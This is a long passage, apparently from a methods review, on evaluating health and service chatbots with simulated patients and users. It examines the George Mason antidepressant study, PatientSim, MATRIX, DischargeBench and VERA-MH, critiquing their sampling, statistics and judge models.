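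Behaviour is easier to recognise than speaking style. The George Mason annotators agreed almost perfectly on which of the three behaviours they were reading (κ = 0.93), and an automatic detector rated the hostile patients' messages as far more toxic than the cooperative patients'. But a measure of how closely each reply stuck to the question scored distracted patients 0.50 and cooperative ones 0.51, so it is almost useless for checking distraction.

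The model behind the simulator may not play some roles convincingly. Most of the eight models that Kyung and colleagues compared had trouble portraying impatience and distrust, perhaps because they were trained to avoid harmful replies. If a patient meant to be hostile is only brisk, a good result is little evidence of how the agent handles angry people.

### How the George Mason scheme compares with PatientSim

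PatientSim describes each patient on four axes: personality, language proficiency, recall of medical history, and confusion. Unlike Shawon and colleagues' scheme, it doesn't separate language from behaviour, but the two can be matched trait by trait.

| Trait | Shawon and colleagues | Kyung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Health literacy | Limited, functional, proficient | None |
| Speech typical of a condition | Depression, illness anxiety disorder | None |
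| Language proficiency | None | Basic, intermediate, advanced |
| Behaviour or personality | Cooperative, distracted, adversarial | Neutral, impatient, overanxious, distrustful, overly positive, verbose |
| Recall of medical history | None | High, low |
| Confusion | None | Normal, high |
| Combinations | 15 | 37 |

PatientSim combines six personalities, three levels of language proficiency and two levels of recall to make 36 simulated patients. A 37th patient is highly confused, with a neutral personality, intermediate proficiency and high recall. Kyung and colleagues kept confusion separate so that it wouldn't overlap with the other traits, so developers can't use PatientSim to test how an agent handles a patient who is both confused and distrustful.

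Recall should be its own axis because the agent needs to respond differently to a user who has forgotten a fact than to one who lacks the word for it. If the man with the sore back doesn't know what his heart pill is called, the agent can ask him to read the label. If he has forgotten that he takes one, the agent has to help him remember, perhaps by asking whether he has ever had heart trouble.

The two teams also checked their patients differently. Four clinicians talked to PatientSim's patients and gave them an average of 3.89 out of 4, but they had read each patient's description first, and people told to expect a distrustful patient are likely to find some distrust. The George Mason annotators had to identify the profile from the conversation, which is a harder test of whether the trait comes across. However, only the clinicians rated how closely each patient resembled a real emergency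 patient. A thorough check would hide the description and ask raters both to identify the profile and to judge how realistic the patient is.

A sensible starting point for most health chatbots is to vary the George Mason literacy levels and behaviours, add PatientSim's language proficiency and recall, and restore the reserved patient. Vagueness about symptoms is worth adding if the chatbot has to work out what is wrong.

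### Choosing among too many combinations

A test that covers every combination of traits soon becomes impractically large. Five linguistic profiles and three behaviours make 15 combinations. Adding four dialects and three age bands makes 180, and pairing each of those with 60 medical profiles takes 10,800 conversations, before any repeats. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) describes a scheme for customer-service agents whose 23 traits and four ways of phrasing the opening request allow about 5.95 trillion different prompts. The team used variations on eight named profiles for their 64,698 conversations.

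The simplest way to run fewer conversations is to vary one trait at a time. Shawon and colleagues mostly did this, trying all five linguistic profiles with cooperative patients and all three behaviours with patients of functional literacy. These tests covered seven of the 15 combinations, with 60 medical profiles for each. For the other eight, such as a hostile patient with limited literacy, the totals imply ten conversations each. The study took 500 conversations instead of 900, but an agent that passes all ten conversations for a combination could still have a failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

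Varying one trait at a time also misses cases where two traits together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. When Khedar and colleagues made the opening request vague instead of simple, the rate at which agents achieved the user's goal fell by 17.3 percentage points for tech-savvy users and 24.7 points for error-prone ones. The drop was noticeably larger for the error-prone users, who were already harder to serve, although the researchers describe the effects as additive.

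Software testers often handle this problem with a pairwise design, a set of test cases in which every level of each trait appears at least once with every level of every other trait. The five linguistic profiles, three behaviours, four dialects and three age bands make 180 possible combinations, but a pairwise design needs only 20. It cannot use fewer, because there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of linguistic profile and dialect, and each combination contains only one of them. If the 60 medical profiles count as another trait, the minimum is 60 × 5 = 300 conversations instead of 10,800.

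A pairwise design can still miss a failure that depends on three traits. The ibuprofen failure occurs only when a patient takes warfarin, can't name it and volunteers little. The 300-conversation design pairs the warfarin profile with the limited-literacy profile only once. Since there are three behaviours, the chance that the patient in that conversation is also withholding is one in three. Even then, the agent might happen to respond correctly.

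Selecting by hazard is better for failures that could seriously hurt someone. The developer lists dangerous replies, works out which patient would prompt each one, and runs that combination many times. This catches the warfarin case by design, but only if someone has thought of it. A pairwise set gives some protection against failures that nobody anticipated.

Neither method can estimate how often the agent will fail in use, because that requires a mix of profiles that matches the expected users. Traits also have to occur together as often as they do among real people. In the PayPal scheme, 30% of simulated users write from the mobile app, and 45% have a desktop or laptop. Because the scheme draws these traits independently, about 13.5% of its users would be using the mobile app on a desktop or laptop. In a health test, drawing age and dementia independently would give a 25-year-old and an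 85-year-old the same chance of having dementia.

A balanced set of simulated patients gives each group enough conversations for a fair comparison, though its overall average still needs reweighting. Jang and colleagues used 320 cases, 20 from each of 16 chapters of the standard classification of diseases. Each chapter has four patients with each of five personalities, and half of its patients have low health literacy. Covering every combination of traits, including education and recall, would have taken 1,440 cases.

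An early test can use far fewer combinations. *MOBAYES* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) used only a cooperative "plain" patient in its main PatientSim experiments with a diagnostic system, and tried adversarial patients separately. That is reasonable for a first look at whether difficult patients affect the system. A product about to go on sale needs a pairwise set for breadth, repeated hazard cases for safety and, if the developer wants to state a failure rate, a third set that matches its users. The developer should report each set's results separately.

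### Does a demographic label produce a stereotype?

Adding a label such as "a 70-year-old Black woman" to a simulated user's prompt may not show how the agent treats older people or members of an ethnic minority, because the model playing the user may write whatever it associates with that label. The developer would then be testing how the agent handles a stereotype and reporting the result as a finding about real people.

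The evidence largely supports the objection, though most of it comes from studies of opinions and survey answers rather than requests for help. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models given a persona sometimes replaced the opinion they were supposed to express with one stereotypical of the persona's demographic group. It also cites researchers who argue that models make the members of a group too much alike. Seshadri and colleagues describe mixed results from demographic prompts, which often fail to bring a model closer to the group's views or rely on harmful stereotypes.

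Two developers could also label the same group differently and get different simulated users. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which draws on prompts from 47 papers, finds that every such prompt involves choosing how to assign the role and which words to use to signal the group. In a set of industry tests, *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) reports that changing or removing details of a persona altered both the outcomes and the differences between groups. The paper treats this as a reason to write detailed personas, but the result also means that a gap between two groups may come from the details a developer happened to choose. Repeating selected tests with other models mostly preserved the main conclusions, which is only partly reassuring because different models can share a stereotype.

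Removing the label doesn't solve the problem, because the simulated user still has to write in some way. When Seshadri and colleagues removed identity cues from the simulated users' instructions, the users still represented some groups of real people worse than others.

It is better to replace the label with specific traits that might affect the agent. Age, sex and pregnancy belong in the medical record when they change the right advice. For language and behaviour, the developer can describe specific habits found in real messages, such as using a local word for a symptom, and give them to only some members of the group. People from the group should then read a sample of the conversations. It also helps to run the test with two differently worded versions of each profile. If the gap between groups changes a lot between versions, the result depends more on the prompt's wording than on the agent.

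Hand-written descriptions can also be shallow. In the PayPal scheme, choosing India as the user's location adds Indian currency and payment methods but doesn't change how the user deals with the agent. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions assume Western norms. Testers can use the India profile to check whether the agent understands a question about a rupee payment, but not to judge how well it serves Indian customers.

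### Agents outside medicine

Language and behaviour matter for almost any agent, but outside medicine the facts of the user's situation replace the medical part of the profile. For a shop's returns agent, these would include what the customer bought, when it arrived and what the returns policy allows. A customer who is one day past a 30-day returns period is much like a patient with a warning sign, because one easily missed fact changes the right answer.

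*From Business Metrics to Behavioral Personas*, by Zhang, Ling and colleagues, presents a framework for testing agents that deal with online sellers. The framework, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from operational business data that are synthetic but keep the statistical properties of real sellers' records. Each simulated seller has seven adjustable personality dimensions. The framework also includes ten adversarial types of seller, designed to provoke five kinds of failure.

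The framework chooses the adversarial user types with a procedure called greedy set cover. It starts from a list of suspected failures and picks the user type that could provoke the most of them. It then picks the type that could provoke the most of the remaining failures, and repeats this until the whole list is covered. This keeps the set small, though not always as small as possible, and the result depends on the quality of the original list.

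Adjustable personalities need calibrating, because behaviour doesn't reliably change in proportion to the numbers in a prompt. Zhang and colleagues measured how each personality setting changed features of the seller's conversation. The effect was large in 41% of the pairings of setting and feature, but only 19% showed a strong linear relationship. For example, raising a seller's impatience from 0.2 to 0.4 might change nothing, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes a lot. The developer should run a few conversations at each setting and choose levels that sound different.

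The researchers used the framework, including its results for each kind of failure, to choose between designs for an agent that enrols sellers. A plain agent failed with 61% of the adversarial sellers, and one that reasoned step by step failed with 50%. Agents that tracked the state of the conversation reached the seller's goal 75–77% of the time, about 37 percentage points more often than the plain agent. This advantage was about the same with stronger and weaker underlying models.

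## A test in detail: 500 simulated conversations with an antidepressant decision aid

Shawon and colleagues' study lets readers trace an error from a patient's choice of words to the drug a system recommends. The same George Mason group built the system, a decision aid designed for home use by people already diagnosed with depression. Alemi, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression* that a focus group of clinicians was sceptical at first and wanted more studies before using the system in their clinics. After the team redesigned it to advise patients directly, clinicians agreed to take referrals from it and discuss its advice. Live monitoring by a person was still only planned in 2025, so if the aid misunderstands someone's history, there may be nobody in the conversation to notice.

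The aid asks about the patient's illnesses, past antidepressants, current medicines and procedures. GPT-4.1 runs the conversation and picks out the medical facts. A search component matches each fact to an entry in a database of standard medical concepts, so "the one for my nerves" might become "fluoxetine". Finally, a statistical program (the advice module) uses the matched entries to recommend one of 15 antidepressants or make no recommendation. The study can show whether the conversation missed a fact or the search picked the wrong entry, but not whether the advice module recommends good treatment.

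### From health records to 60 medical profiles

The medical profiles draw on the All of Us records of 58,446 patients with depression. No simulated patient is a copy of a real one. A program assembles each profile from features in the records, in four stages:

1. It shortlists the 500 features that best predict response to a particular antidepressant.
2. It draws an age and a gender, in proportion to how common they are in All of Us.
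3. It goes through the shortlist in random order and adds each feature that passes a test against the features already in the profile.
4. It adds three to five features from outside the shortlist, each of which must be clearly associated with something already in the profile.

The third stage tests a candidate feature v against each feature s already in the profile, using the risk ratio P(response | s and v) / P(response | s). Suppose 40% of patients with generalized anxiety disorder respond to the drug, and 50% of those who also have high cholesterol do. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25, which lies between the limits of 0.67 and 7, so the program adds high cholesterol to the profile. If only 20% of patients with both conditions responded, the ratio would be 0.5 and the program would reject it. In the fourth stage, the ratio must exceed 1.5 for at least one feature in the profile.

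The printed formula is hard to reconcile with the reported numbers. A probability can't be more than 1, so the ratio can't be more than 1 / P(response | s). With a response rate of 40%, which Shawon and colleagues use as an example, the maximum is 2.5, yet they report an average ratio of 2.64. Their upper limit of 7 could reject a candidate only if fewer than about one in seven patients with feature s responded.

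The finished profiles are also oddly short, with only a few features each, even though the program tries all 500 on the shortlist. Most medical features probably change the chance of response modestly, which would put their ratios well inside the limits, so hundreds should pass under the printed formula.

The appendix doesn't resolve this. It describes the quantity as a risk ratio between two features and explains the upper limit as a way to avoid redundant features. That sounds more like a measure of how often the two features occur together, such as P(v | s) / P(v | not s), which has no such limit. The researchers may instead have calculated response to a given drug across all patients, including those who never took it, which would make P(response | s) small and large ratios possible. Anyone who wants to reuse the method should check the released code first.

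The appendix also differs from the main text in how the limits apply. Every ratio must fall within them in the main text, but only the largest must in the appendix. Under the appendix's rule, a feature that sharply lowers the chance of response alongside one condition could still be included because of its ratio with another condition.

A second program then selects from the generated patients so that their predicted chances of response follow a binomial distribution, the pattern you would get by counting heads in repeated sets of coin tosses. For a group of 100 patients with an average response rate of 40%, about 64% of those selected have a predicted chance between roughly 35% and 45%. Only a few percent fall below 30% or above 50%.

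This is a poor way to reproduce the variety among real patients. The binomial distribution describes how the number of responders would vary from one group of 100 patients to the next, not how much patients differ from each other. The spread of predicted chances also narrows as the group grows, so in a group of 10,000, most patients would have a predicted chance between 39.5% and 40.5%. Real patients include some who will almost certainly respond and some who almost certainly won't, and this procedure leaves most of them out.

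None of these problems affects the study's main comparison much, because the same 60 medical profiles appear with every way of speaking. But they do mean the study's averages aren't estimates for patients with depression in general.

### How 630 conversations become 500

The researchers set up three overlapping experiments. The first varied only the language (300 conversations), the second varied only the behaviour (180), and the third covered all 15 combinations with ten medical profiles each (150).

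These add up to 630, but some conversations belong to more than one experiment. The 60 conversations with cooperative patients of functional literacy count in both the first and the second. Seven of the 15 combinations in the third had already been run, so another 70 conversations are counted twice. Without the duplicates, the total is 500.

The overlap affects how some results should be read, because they pool all the conversations for a linguistic profile. Functional literacy has 180 conversations, two-thirds of them with distracted or hostile patients. The other four linguistic profiles have 80 conversations each, a quarter of them with such patients. Limited and proficient literacy therefore have the same mix of behaviours and can be compared directly, but the pooled figure for functional literacy comes from a more difficult group of patients.

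### Checking the simulated patients

The researchers had to know that the simulated patient had stated the facts correctly before they could blame the aid for an error. Two people, one with a graduate degree in psychology and the other a nurse practitioner, labelled 1,787 facts from 100 conversations as accurate, inaccurate or unsupported (absent from the patient's profile). Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled all 8,210 facts that the patients expressed in the 500 conversations. It labelled 96.6% accurate, 1.1% inaccurate and 2.3% unsupported.

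When nearly every fact is correct, a careless rater who marks them all as accurate will nearly always be right. To guard against this, the researchers swapped 292 of the 1,787 facts for similar but incorrect ones. To find each replacement, a program searched two standard medical vocabularies for the 20 concepts closest to the original and went through them in random order. It skipped broader or narrower versions of the original and took the first concept that was far enough from it in the vocabulary's hierarchy.

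The labels were much less reliable for the planted errors. The two people's agreement fell from κ = 0.73 on the unaltered facts to 0.30 on the altered ones, and the judge model's agreement with them fell from 0.78 to 0.24. The two people still gave the same label to about 76% of the altered facts, but a κ of 0.30 implies that they would have agreed on about 66% by chance.

Low agreement shows that the raters were unreliable on subtle changes, but not how many of the planted errors each rater caught. The detection rate would be more useful, and it is easy to calculate because the researchers know which facts they altered.

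The headline figure of 96.6% is probably still about right. Even if the judge model missed half of the inaccurate statements, only about 2% of all statements would be inaccurate. But the judge can't be trusted to confirm that a particular fact was conveyed accurately.

Invented facts were a bigger problem, at least with distracted patients who had functional literacy. The judge marked 99 of 988 facts as unsupported in their conversations (10.0%), compared with 4 of 952 for cooperative patients with the same literacy (0.4%). A person would probably have marked fewer, because in the 100 conversations that people had also checked, the judge marked 76 facts as unsupported that the people hadn't.

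Details invented by the simulated patients can make the aid look worse than it is. Over the 500 conversations, the aid recorded 151 items that weren't on the list of facts it was supposed to collect, including 84 medicines. The aid is right to record an invented medicine, but if that changes its recommendation, the test counts the change as a mistake. Among patients with functional literacy, the recommendation was right for 70% of cooperative patients and 58% of distracted ones, and some of that difference may come from the simulator rather than the aid.

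### Where the decision aid went wrong

The conversation worked fairly well. The aid picked up 93% of the 2,819 facts it should have, including 94% of diagnoses and 84% of medicines. Most of the problems occurred in the next step, when the search component had to match what the patient said to the database.

The search turns each phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and ranks the database entries by how closely they match it. Only the top-ranked entry goes to the advice module. If the patient means fluoxetine and fluoxetine comes second, the advice module works from the wrong entry.

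The table shows how often the right entry came first, how often it was in the top 20, and the share of facts for which the aid never retrieved it. It also gives a score for the final recommendation (F1, explained below).

| Linguistic profile | Right entry first | Right entry in top 20 | Never retrieved | Recommendation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited literacy | 47.6% | 71.5% | 12.0% | 0.48 |
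| Functional literacy | 69.6% | 83.1% | 8.8% | 0.59 |
| Proficient literacy | 81.9% | 85.2% | 10.2% | 0.73 |
| Depression | 62.0% | 79.5% | 9.8% | 0.61 |
| Illness anxiety disorder | 63.7% | 77.9% | 9.9% | 0.69 |

The first three columns of figures pool all behaviours, while the F1 scores are for cooperative patients only. Elsewhere the study reports 47.9%, 69.1% and 81.6% for the three literacy levels, but these differ too little from the figures in the table to matter.

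The gap between limited and proficient literacy is 34.3 percentage points when the right entry must rank first, but only 13.7 points when it can appear anywhere in the top 20. So about 60% of the gap arises because the search found the right entry but ranked it too low. The share of facts never retrieved hardly differs between the two groups. Developers can fix a bad ranking more easily than a missing entry. They could have a language model choose among the top 20 using the rest of the conversation, or have the aid ask, "Is that fluoxetine, also called Prozac?" Shawon and colleagues also suggest clarifying questions.

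A wrong match matters less if the patient gets the same recommendation anyway, so the researchers also scored the recommendations. They used F1, which combines two measures. For a given drug, precision is the share of the aid's recommendations of that drug that were right. Recall is the share of patients who should have been recommended the drug and were. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

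Suppose sertraline is the right answer for 20 patients, and the aid recommends it to 30, including 15 of those 20. Precision is 15/30 = 0.50, recall is 15/20 = 0.75, and F1 is 0.60. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so an aid that recommended sertraline to everybody would score badly. The researchers calculated F1 for each possible answer and averaged the results, giving more weight to answers that were right for more patients.

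F1 was 0.48 for patients with limited literacy and 0.73 for those with proficient literacy. Recall is easier to interpret because, averaged this way, it equals the share of all patients who got the right recommendation. That share was 61% for limited literacy and 80% for proficient literacy, or roughly 37 and 48 of the 60 patients in each group. With so few patients, the size of the difference is uncertain. Treating the two sets of conversations as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 35 percentage points. The difference in matching is much more certain because it is based on more than 450 facts in each group.

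Better matching didn't always go with better recommendations. The right entry ranked first for only 63.7% of the facts from patients with illness anxiety disorder, but their F1 of 0.69 was close to that of proficient patients. They also talked the most, accurately expressing 1,146 facts, counting repeats, in 60 cooperative conversations, compared with 935 for patients with functional literacy. An anxious patient who repeats a symptom may give the aid several chances to get it right.

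Results were surprisingly good for the hostile patients. Shawon and colleagues write that distracted and hostile exchanges had lower precision and recall, but their figures don't support this for hostility. Among patients with functional literacy, F1 was 0.70 for hostile patients and 0.59 for cooperative ones, with much higher precision (0.74 against 0.58) and slightly lower recall (0.68 against 0.70). This is probably because the hostile patients expressed more facts accurately (1,087 against 935). They insulted the aid but still answered its questions, which a real person that angry might refuse to do.

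Recall for the less common combinations ranges from 0.34 for distracted patients with limited literacy to 0.90 for hostile patients with proficient literacy. Each score comes from ten conversations, so a single conversation changes it by ten percentage points. The 0.34 score is a good reason to run more conversations with that group, but ten are too few to conclude much yet.

### What counts as the right antidepressant

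In these scores, a recommendation is right if it matches the one the advice module makes from the patient's complete profile. A perfect score would mean that the aid lost nothing important in the conversation. It wouldn't mean that the patient got the best drug, because any mistake in the advice module would affect both recommendations, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

The quality of the advice depends partly on how the group defines response. Health records rarely state whether a patient's depression lifted, so the group uses ten weeks on the same drug as a proxy for recovery.

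Alemi, Aljuaid and colleagues (2021) provide the evidence for this substitute in *A surrogate measure for patient reported symptom remission in administrative data*. They used data from STAR\*D, a large US study of antidepressants that recorded both symptoms and prescriptions. From the pattern of prescriptions, they predicted which patients' scores on a standard depression scale had fallen by at least half. On 350 cases held out for testing, the prediction scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

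That is a high score, but the pattern is better at identifying failure than success. Patients who switched drugs had almost never improved. Of those who took the same drug for 14 weeks, 770 had improved and 594 hadn't, so more than four in ten were staying on a drug that hadn't halved their symptoms. The rule in the 2021 study also required an adequate dose, which the simulation study's definition omits. And patients sometimes stop or switch for reasons unrelated to how well the drug works, such as a change in insurance coverage.

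Halving a depression score is also a loose definition of remission. Psychiatrists usually call that a response and reserve "remission" for patients with few symptoms left.

The only evidence so far that following the advice helps patients is observational. In 2025, Alemi and colleagues reported that patients were 17.5% more likely to benefit when their clinicians' choices matched the system's advice. But they measured benefit by whether patients stayed on the drug, and the clinicians who agreed with the system may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The researchers planned a randomized trial, which would be a much better test.

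The literacy gap doesn't depend on any of this, because the researchers applied the same standard to every way of speaking. But we can't use the fall in F1 to estimate how many people would stay depressed. F1 also gives equal weight to a wrong drug and a missing recommendation, although a patient who gets no recommendation may ask a doctor instead.

### Would real patients show the same gap?

The study's most important finding is that the aid does worse for patients with limited health literacy. The direction of this finding was close to certain before the first conversation, because the prompts made these patients use fewer medical terms than proficient ones (an average of 4.3, against 11.7), and the aid had to match their words to a database of technical terms.

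The developers still learned from the test that the loss was large for these patients, that most of it came from the ranking, and that it affected the recommendation. A developer who knew only that the aid had picked up 93% of the facts in conversation might have thought it was nearly ready.

Some of the errors may have been impossible to avoid. When the raters checked whether a patient had expressed a fact accurately, they accepted "happy pills" for Prozac because the basic meaning was intact, but the phrase could describe many antidepressants. A patient can therefore pass the accuracy check without identifying the drug, and the aid then loses a point for failing to identify it. A pharmacist could read the transcripts and try to name each patient's drug, which would show how much information was available to the aid. If the pharmacist did well and the aid didn't, the aid's search would be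 at fault, but if both did badly, the aid would need to ask better questions.

The size of the gap among real patients would depend on how much their writing differs, and some evidence suggests that it differs less than in the simulation. *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy* analysed 283,216 messages that 6,941 patients in northern California had sent to their doctors. The researchers built three automatic measures of literacy from the patients' writing and compared them with the patients' own reports of their health literacy. The measures had C-statistics of 0.61 to 0.74, which means that, given one patient with limited literacy and one without, they would pick out the one with limited literacy 61–74% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

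In the George Mason study, by contrast, the judge model picked the correct linguistic profile out of five for 96% of the conversations. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one is based on messages to a doctor and self-reported literacy, and the other on interviews with simulated patients. But they suggest that real patients with different levels of literacy write much more alike than simulated ones. Many people with limited health literacy, for example, know the name of their antidepressant because they have to ask for it at the pharmacy.

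Other differences could make the real gap larger. In the journal version, *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, the literacy levels are meant to capture comprehension as well as vocabulary, but the profiles describe only how the patient talks. A real patient who misunderstands a question about "procedures" might leave out something important. Using GPT-4.1 on both sides may also have hidden part of the gap.

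Shawon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their simulated patients with real ones and that they used only two annotators. They call for clinical validation in the groups that the aid serves worst. Before that, the researchers could run a smaller study. They could measure people's health literacy, ask them to describe their own illnesses and medicines, check the answers against each person's records, and run the descriptions through the aid's search component. Participants would receive no advice, so they couldn't be harmed by it, and the researchers would learn how much of the 34-point gap remains when real people choose the words.

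## What other simulation-only tests have found

Three other tests without real users cover more models than the antidepressant study and look for different kinds of failure. MATRIX checks whether agents that take medical histories avoid a list of hazards. DischargeBench measures how well models explain discharge instructions to hospital patients with different personalities. VERA-MH examines how general-purpose chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal.

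### MATRIX: a conversation for each hazard

In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) tested agents that question patients before or after routine care, for example about flashing lights after a cataract operation. They borrowed safety engineering methods also used for ships, cars and aircraft, instead of starting with a set of patients.

They first listed 17 things a patient might do in the conversation, such as reporting an emergency symptom or changing the subject. For each one, they wrote how a safe agent should respond, which gave 28 expected behaviours. They then identified 40 hazards using SHARD, a method that applies a set of keywords to each expected behaviour to work out how it could fail. For instance, if a patient corrects the agent's summary, the agent should change it and read it back, and one hazard is that it repeats the old version.

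A list like this shows a reviewer which hazards the test covers and which it leaves out. But the list's quality depends on the people who write it, in this case AI developers, one clinician and one safety practitioner.

The simulated patient, PatBot, is a language model with a short prompt. It plays a moderately anxious person who keeps replies short, says "um" now and then and avoids medical terms. The prompt then adds one of the 17 behaviours, such as ordering the agent to help with the shopping, so PatBot's manner stays much the same from one behaviour to the next.

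A human-factors researcher tried several models in the role and chose Llama-3.3-70B at a low temperature, a setting that makes replies less varied. At that setting, the model followed the script in every trial conversation, compared with 71% of them at a high temperature. Judging by the scores, each setting had only 14 trials, so the perfect result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19%.

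The judge model, BehvJudge, passes or fails each conversation. To check it, Lim and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write 80 safe conversations and then rewrite each one twice with a hazard added, making 240 in total. Ten clinicians labelled 24 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became the judge, caught 99.9% of the conversations with hazards, and the clinicians caught 95%. Each passed only 84% of the safe ones.

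BehvJudge is prompted to report a hazard when in doubt, which is sensible for screening but lowers every agent's score. If the judge fails 16% of safe conversations, a perfect agent will score about 84%, and an agent that scores 69% may be safe in about 82% of conversations (0.69 / 0.84). This correction could be too generous, because o1 may have accidentally written hazards into some of the "safe" conversations. The clinicians failed just as many of them as the judge did.

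Five models then took histories from PatBot in 2,100 conversations across ten areas of medicine. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 69%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, GPT-4o 61%, Llama-3-70B 47% and Llama-3-8B 20%. Since Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, its small lead may not be real.

An agent's score depended heavily on what the patient did. Claude passed 93% of conversations in which the patient brought up politics, but 57% of those with ordinary small talk. Scores were lowest in emergencies. When the patient reported an emergency symptom that the agent had instructions for, the five models passed 18% of conversations on average, and none passed more than 30%. For emergencies outside the agent's specialty, the average was 33%.

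Some of those failures may come from the test itself. The agents' prompt tells them to ask patients with an emergency outside their specialty to contact the emergency services. But the list of hazards for that situation includes asking the patient to call an ambulance as an example of bad advice, so an agent could fail for following its instructions. The list also requires an agent to continue its routine questions after acknowledging an emergency it has instructions for, so an agent that told the patient to get help and stopped there might fail too. Someone would have to read the failed transcripts to find out how many were dangerous.

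The list has at least one other apparent mistake. It gives small talk the same two hazards as unintelligible speech, and small talk was one of the two situations hardest for the candidate judge models to grade.

### DischargeBench: teaching distrustful patients

In DischargeBench, which Jang and colleagues released in September 2026, the agent already has the medical facts and must teach them to a patient who is about to go home. Eight models each had five conversations with each of 320 simulated patients, 12,800 in all. Llama-3.3-70B played every patient. A smaller model, the orchestrator, checked each message. It could correct the patient, make the patient rewrite a message, or end the session if the patient kept falling out of character, but it never interfered with the agent.

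After the conversation, the patient answered six questions, such as what the diagnosis was and which symptoms would require a return to hospital. A program first removed the diagnosis, treatments and medical history from the profile, so that the patient had to rely on what the agent had said. A judge model then compared the answers with the discharge note. GPT-5.5 had the highest average score, 0.72 out of 1, and MedGemma-4b-it, a small medical model, had the lowest, 0.42.

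All eight models scored lowest with distrustful patients and second lowest with anxious ones. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.80 with neutral patients to 0.53 with distrustful ones, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.55 to 0.29. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, varied least, with scores from 0.51 to 0.59. Its 0.51 with distrustful patients was almost as high as GPT-5.5's score.

It isn't clear how much of this drop is a failure to teach. GPT-5.5 covered 64% of the required topics with distrustful patients, not far below the 73% it covered with patients who played down their symptoms. Most of the very low scores came from distrustful patients who failed to restate their diagnosis. But the simulated patient was still playing its role when it answered the questions, and a model told to doubt the clinician may reject a diagnosis it understood. Rejection matters too, since a patient who doesn't believe the diagnosis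 may not take the medicine, but it needs a different fix. The researchers could distinguish rejection from misunderstanding by putting the same questions to a neutral model that has only read the transcript.

Sessions that ended early also lowered the scores. Across all models, 16.9% of sessions with distrustful patients ended early, compared with 2.2% of those with neutral patients. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 16% and 1%. Even if every session with a distrustful patient that ended early had scored zero, the completed sessions would have averaged about 0.63, still well below 0.80.

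The other traits had little effect on whether a session finished. The incomplete rate was 8.2% for patients with high health literacy and 5.6% for those with low literacy. It ranged from 6.4% to 7.3% across education levels and from 6.5% to 7.2% across levels of recall. Jang and colleagues broke comprehension down by personality but not by these traits, so their results neither support nor contradict the large literacy gap in the antidepressant study.

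The agents' prompt also stated each patient's education level, health literacy and personality, which an agent in a hospital wouldn't be given. It would have to infer, for example, that a patient was distrustful, so it might do worse.

A judge model split the agents' speech into separate medical claims and marked each one as appropriate, questionable or harmful. It found about three harmful claims in 10,000 that GPT-5.5 itself had introduced, compared with about three in 100 for MedGemma-4b-it.

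Three physicians checked 80 claims. They confirmed 17 of the 35 that the judge had labeled harmful, but they also rated as harmful 4 of 30 that it had labeled appropriate and that the discharge note didn't cover. Jang and colleagues conclude that the judge labels too many claims harmful and that the reported rates are probably too high.

The real rates of harmful advice could be much higher than the reported ones, because the judge passes far more claims than it flags. If it flagged 10 claims and passed 500 of the kind the physicians checked, then at the rates the physicians found, about 5 of the flagged claims and 67 of the passed ones would be harmful. The estimate of 67 is very uncertain because it is based on 30 claims from eight models, but even the bottom of its 95% interval, about 19, is more than the 10 claims the judge flagged.

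### VERA-MH: users who may be suicidal

In VERA-MH, language models play all the users. Spring Health, a mental-health company, helped develop it, and most of the researchers work there. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an early version with ten user profiles, which varied in suicide risk and in how openly the person talks about it. Three models played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

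The grading covers whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of what an AI should do. GPT-4o judged the 90 conversations and found potentially very harmful failures in asking about risk in 45, in guiding the person to help in 50, and in respecting limits in three. In two of those three, the chatbot shared information about suicide methods. GPT-4o found no failures this serious in noticing risk or being supportive. The chatbots generally noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't ask whether the person was thinking of suicide or say where to get help.

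Clinicians mostly agreed with the judge's grades. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement with one another was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to κ. The judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. When two clinicians differed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. The four judge models that Bentley and colleagues tried missed 15–23% of the failures that the clinicians considered most serious.

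The simulated users were less reliable than the judge. When clinicians read the conversations, their ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the other ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings matched the intended level of disclosure only 36.5% of the time, while random guessing among the three levels would match about a third of the time.

So the profiles barely controlled how openly the simulated users spoke. This is a serious weakness in a suicide test, because the hardest users to help are those who only hint at what they are thinking. The absence of serious failures in noticing risk is therefore hard to interpret. Until the simulator improves, it would be better to group the conversations by how much clinicians saw the users disclose than by how much the prompt asked them to disclose.

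*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version from May 2026. It has 100 profiles, with 30 each at high, medium and low risk and 10 at no risk. Each profile has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. The simulated users could leave when they stopped getting anything useful, and many did, apparently in frustration. The researchers ran this version on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and estimate that testing one provider costs about $220.

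The judge now works through up to 35 narrow questions, starting with the most serious failures. The log shows which question a chatbot failed, which is more useful to a developer than a total score. Belli and colleagues call for a separate study of how realistic the new simulated users are, and they don't report whether the new profiles control disclosure any better.

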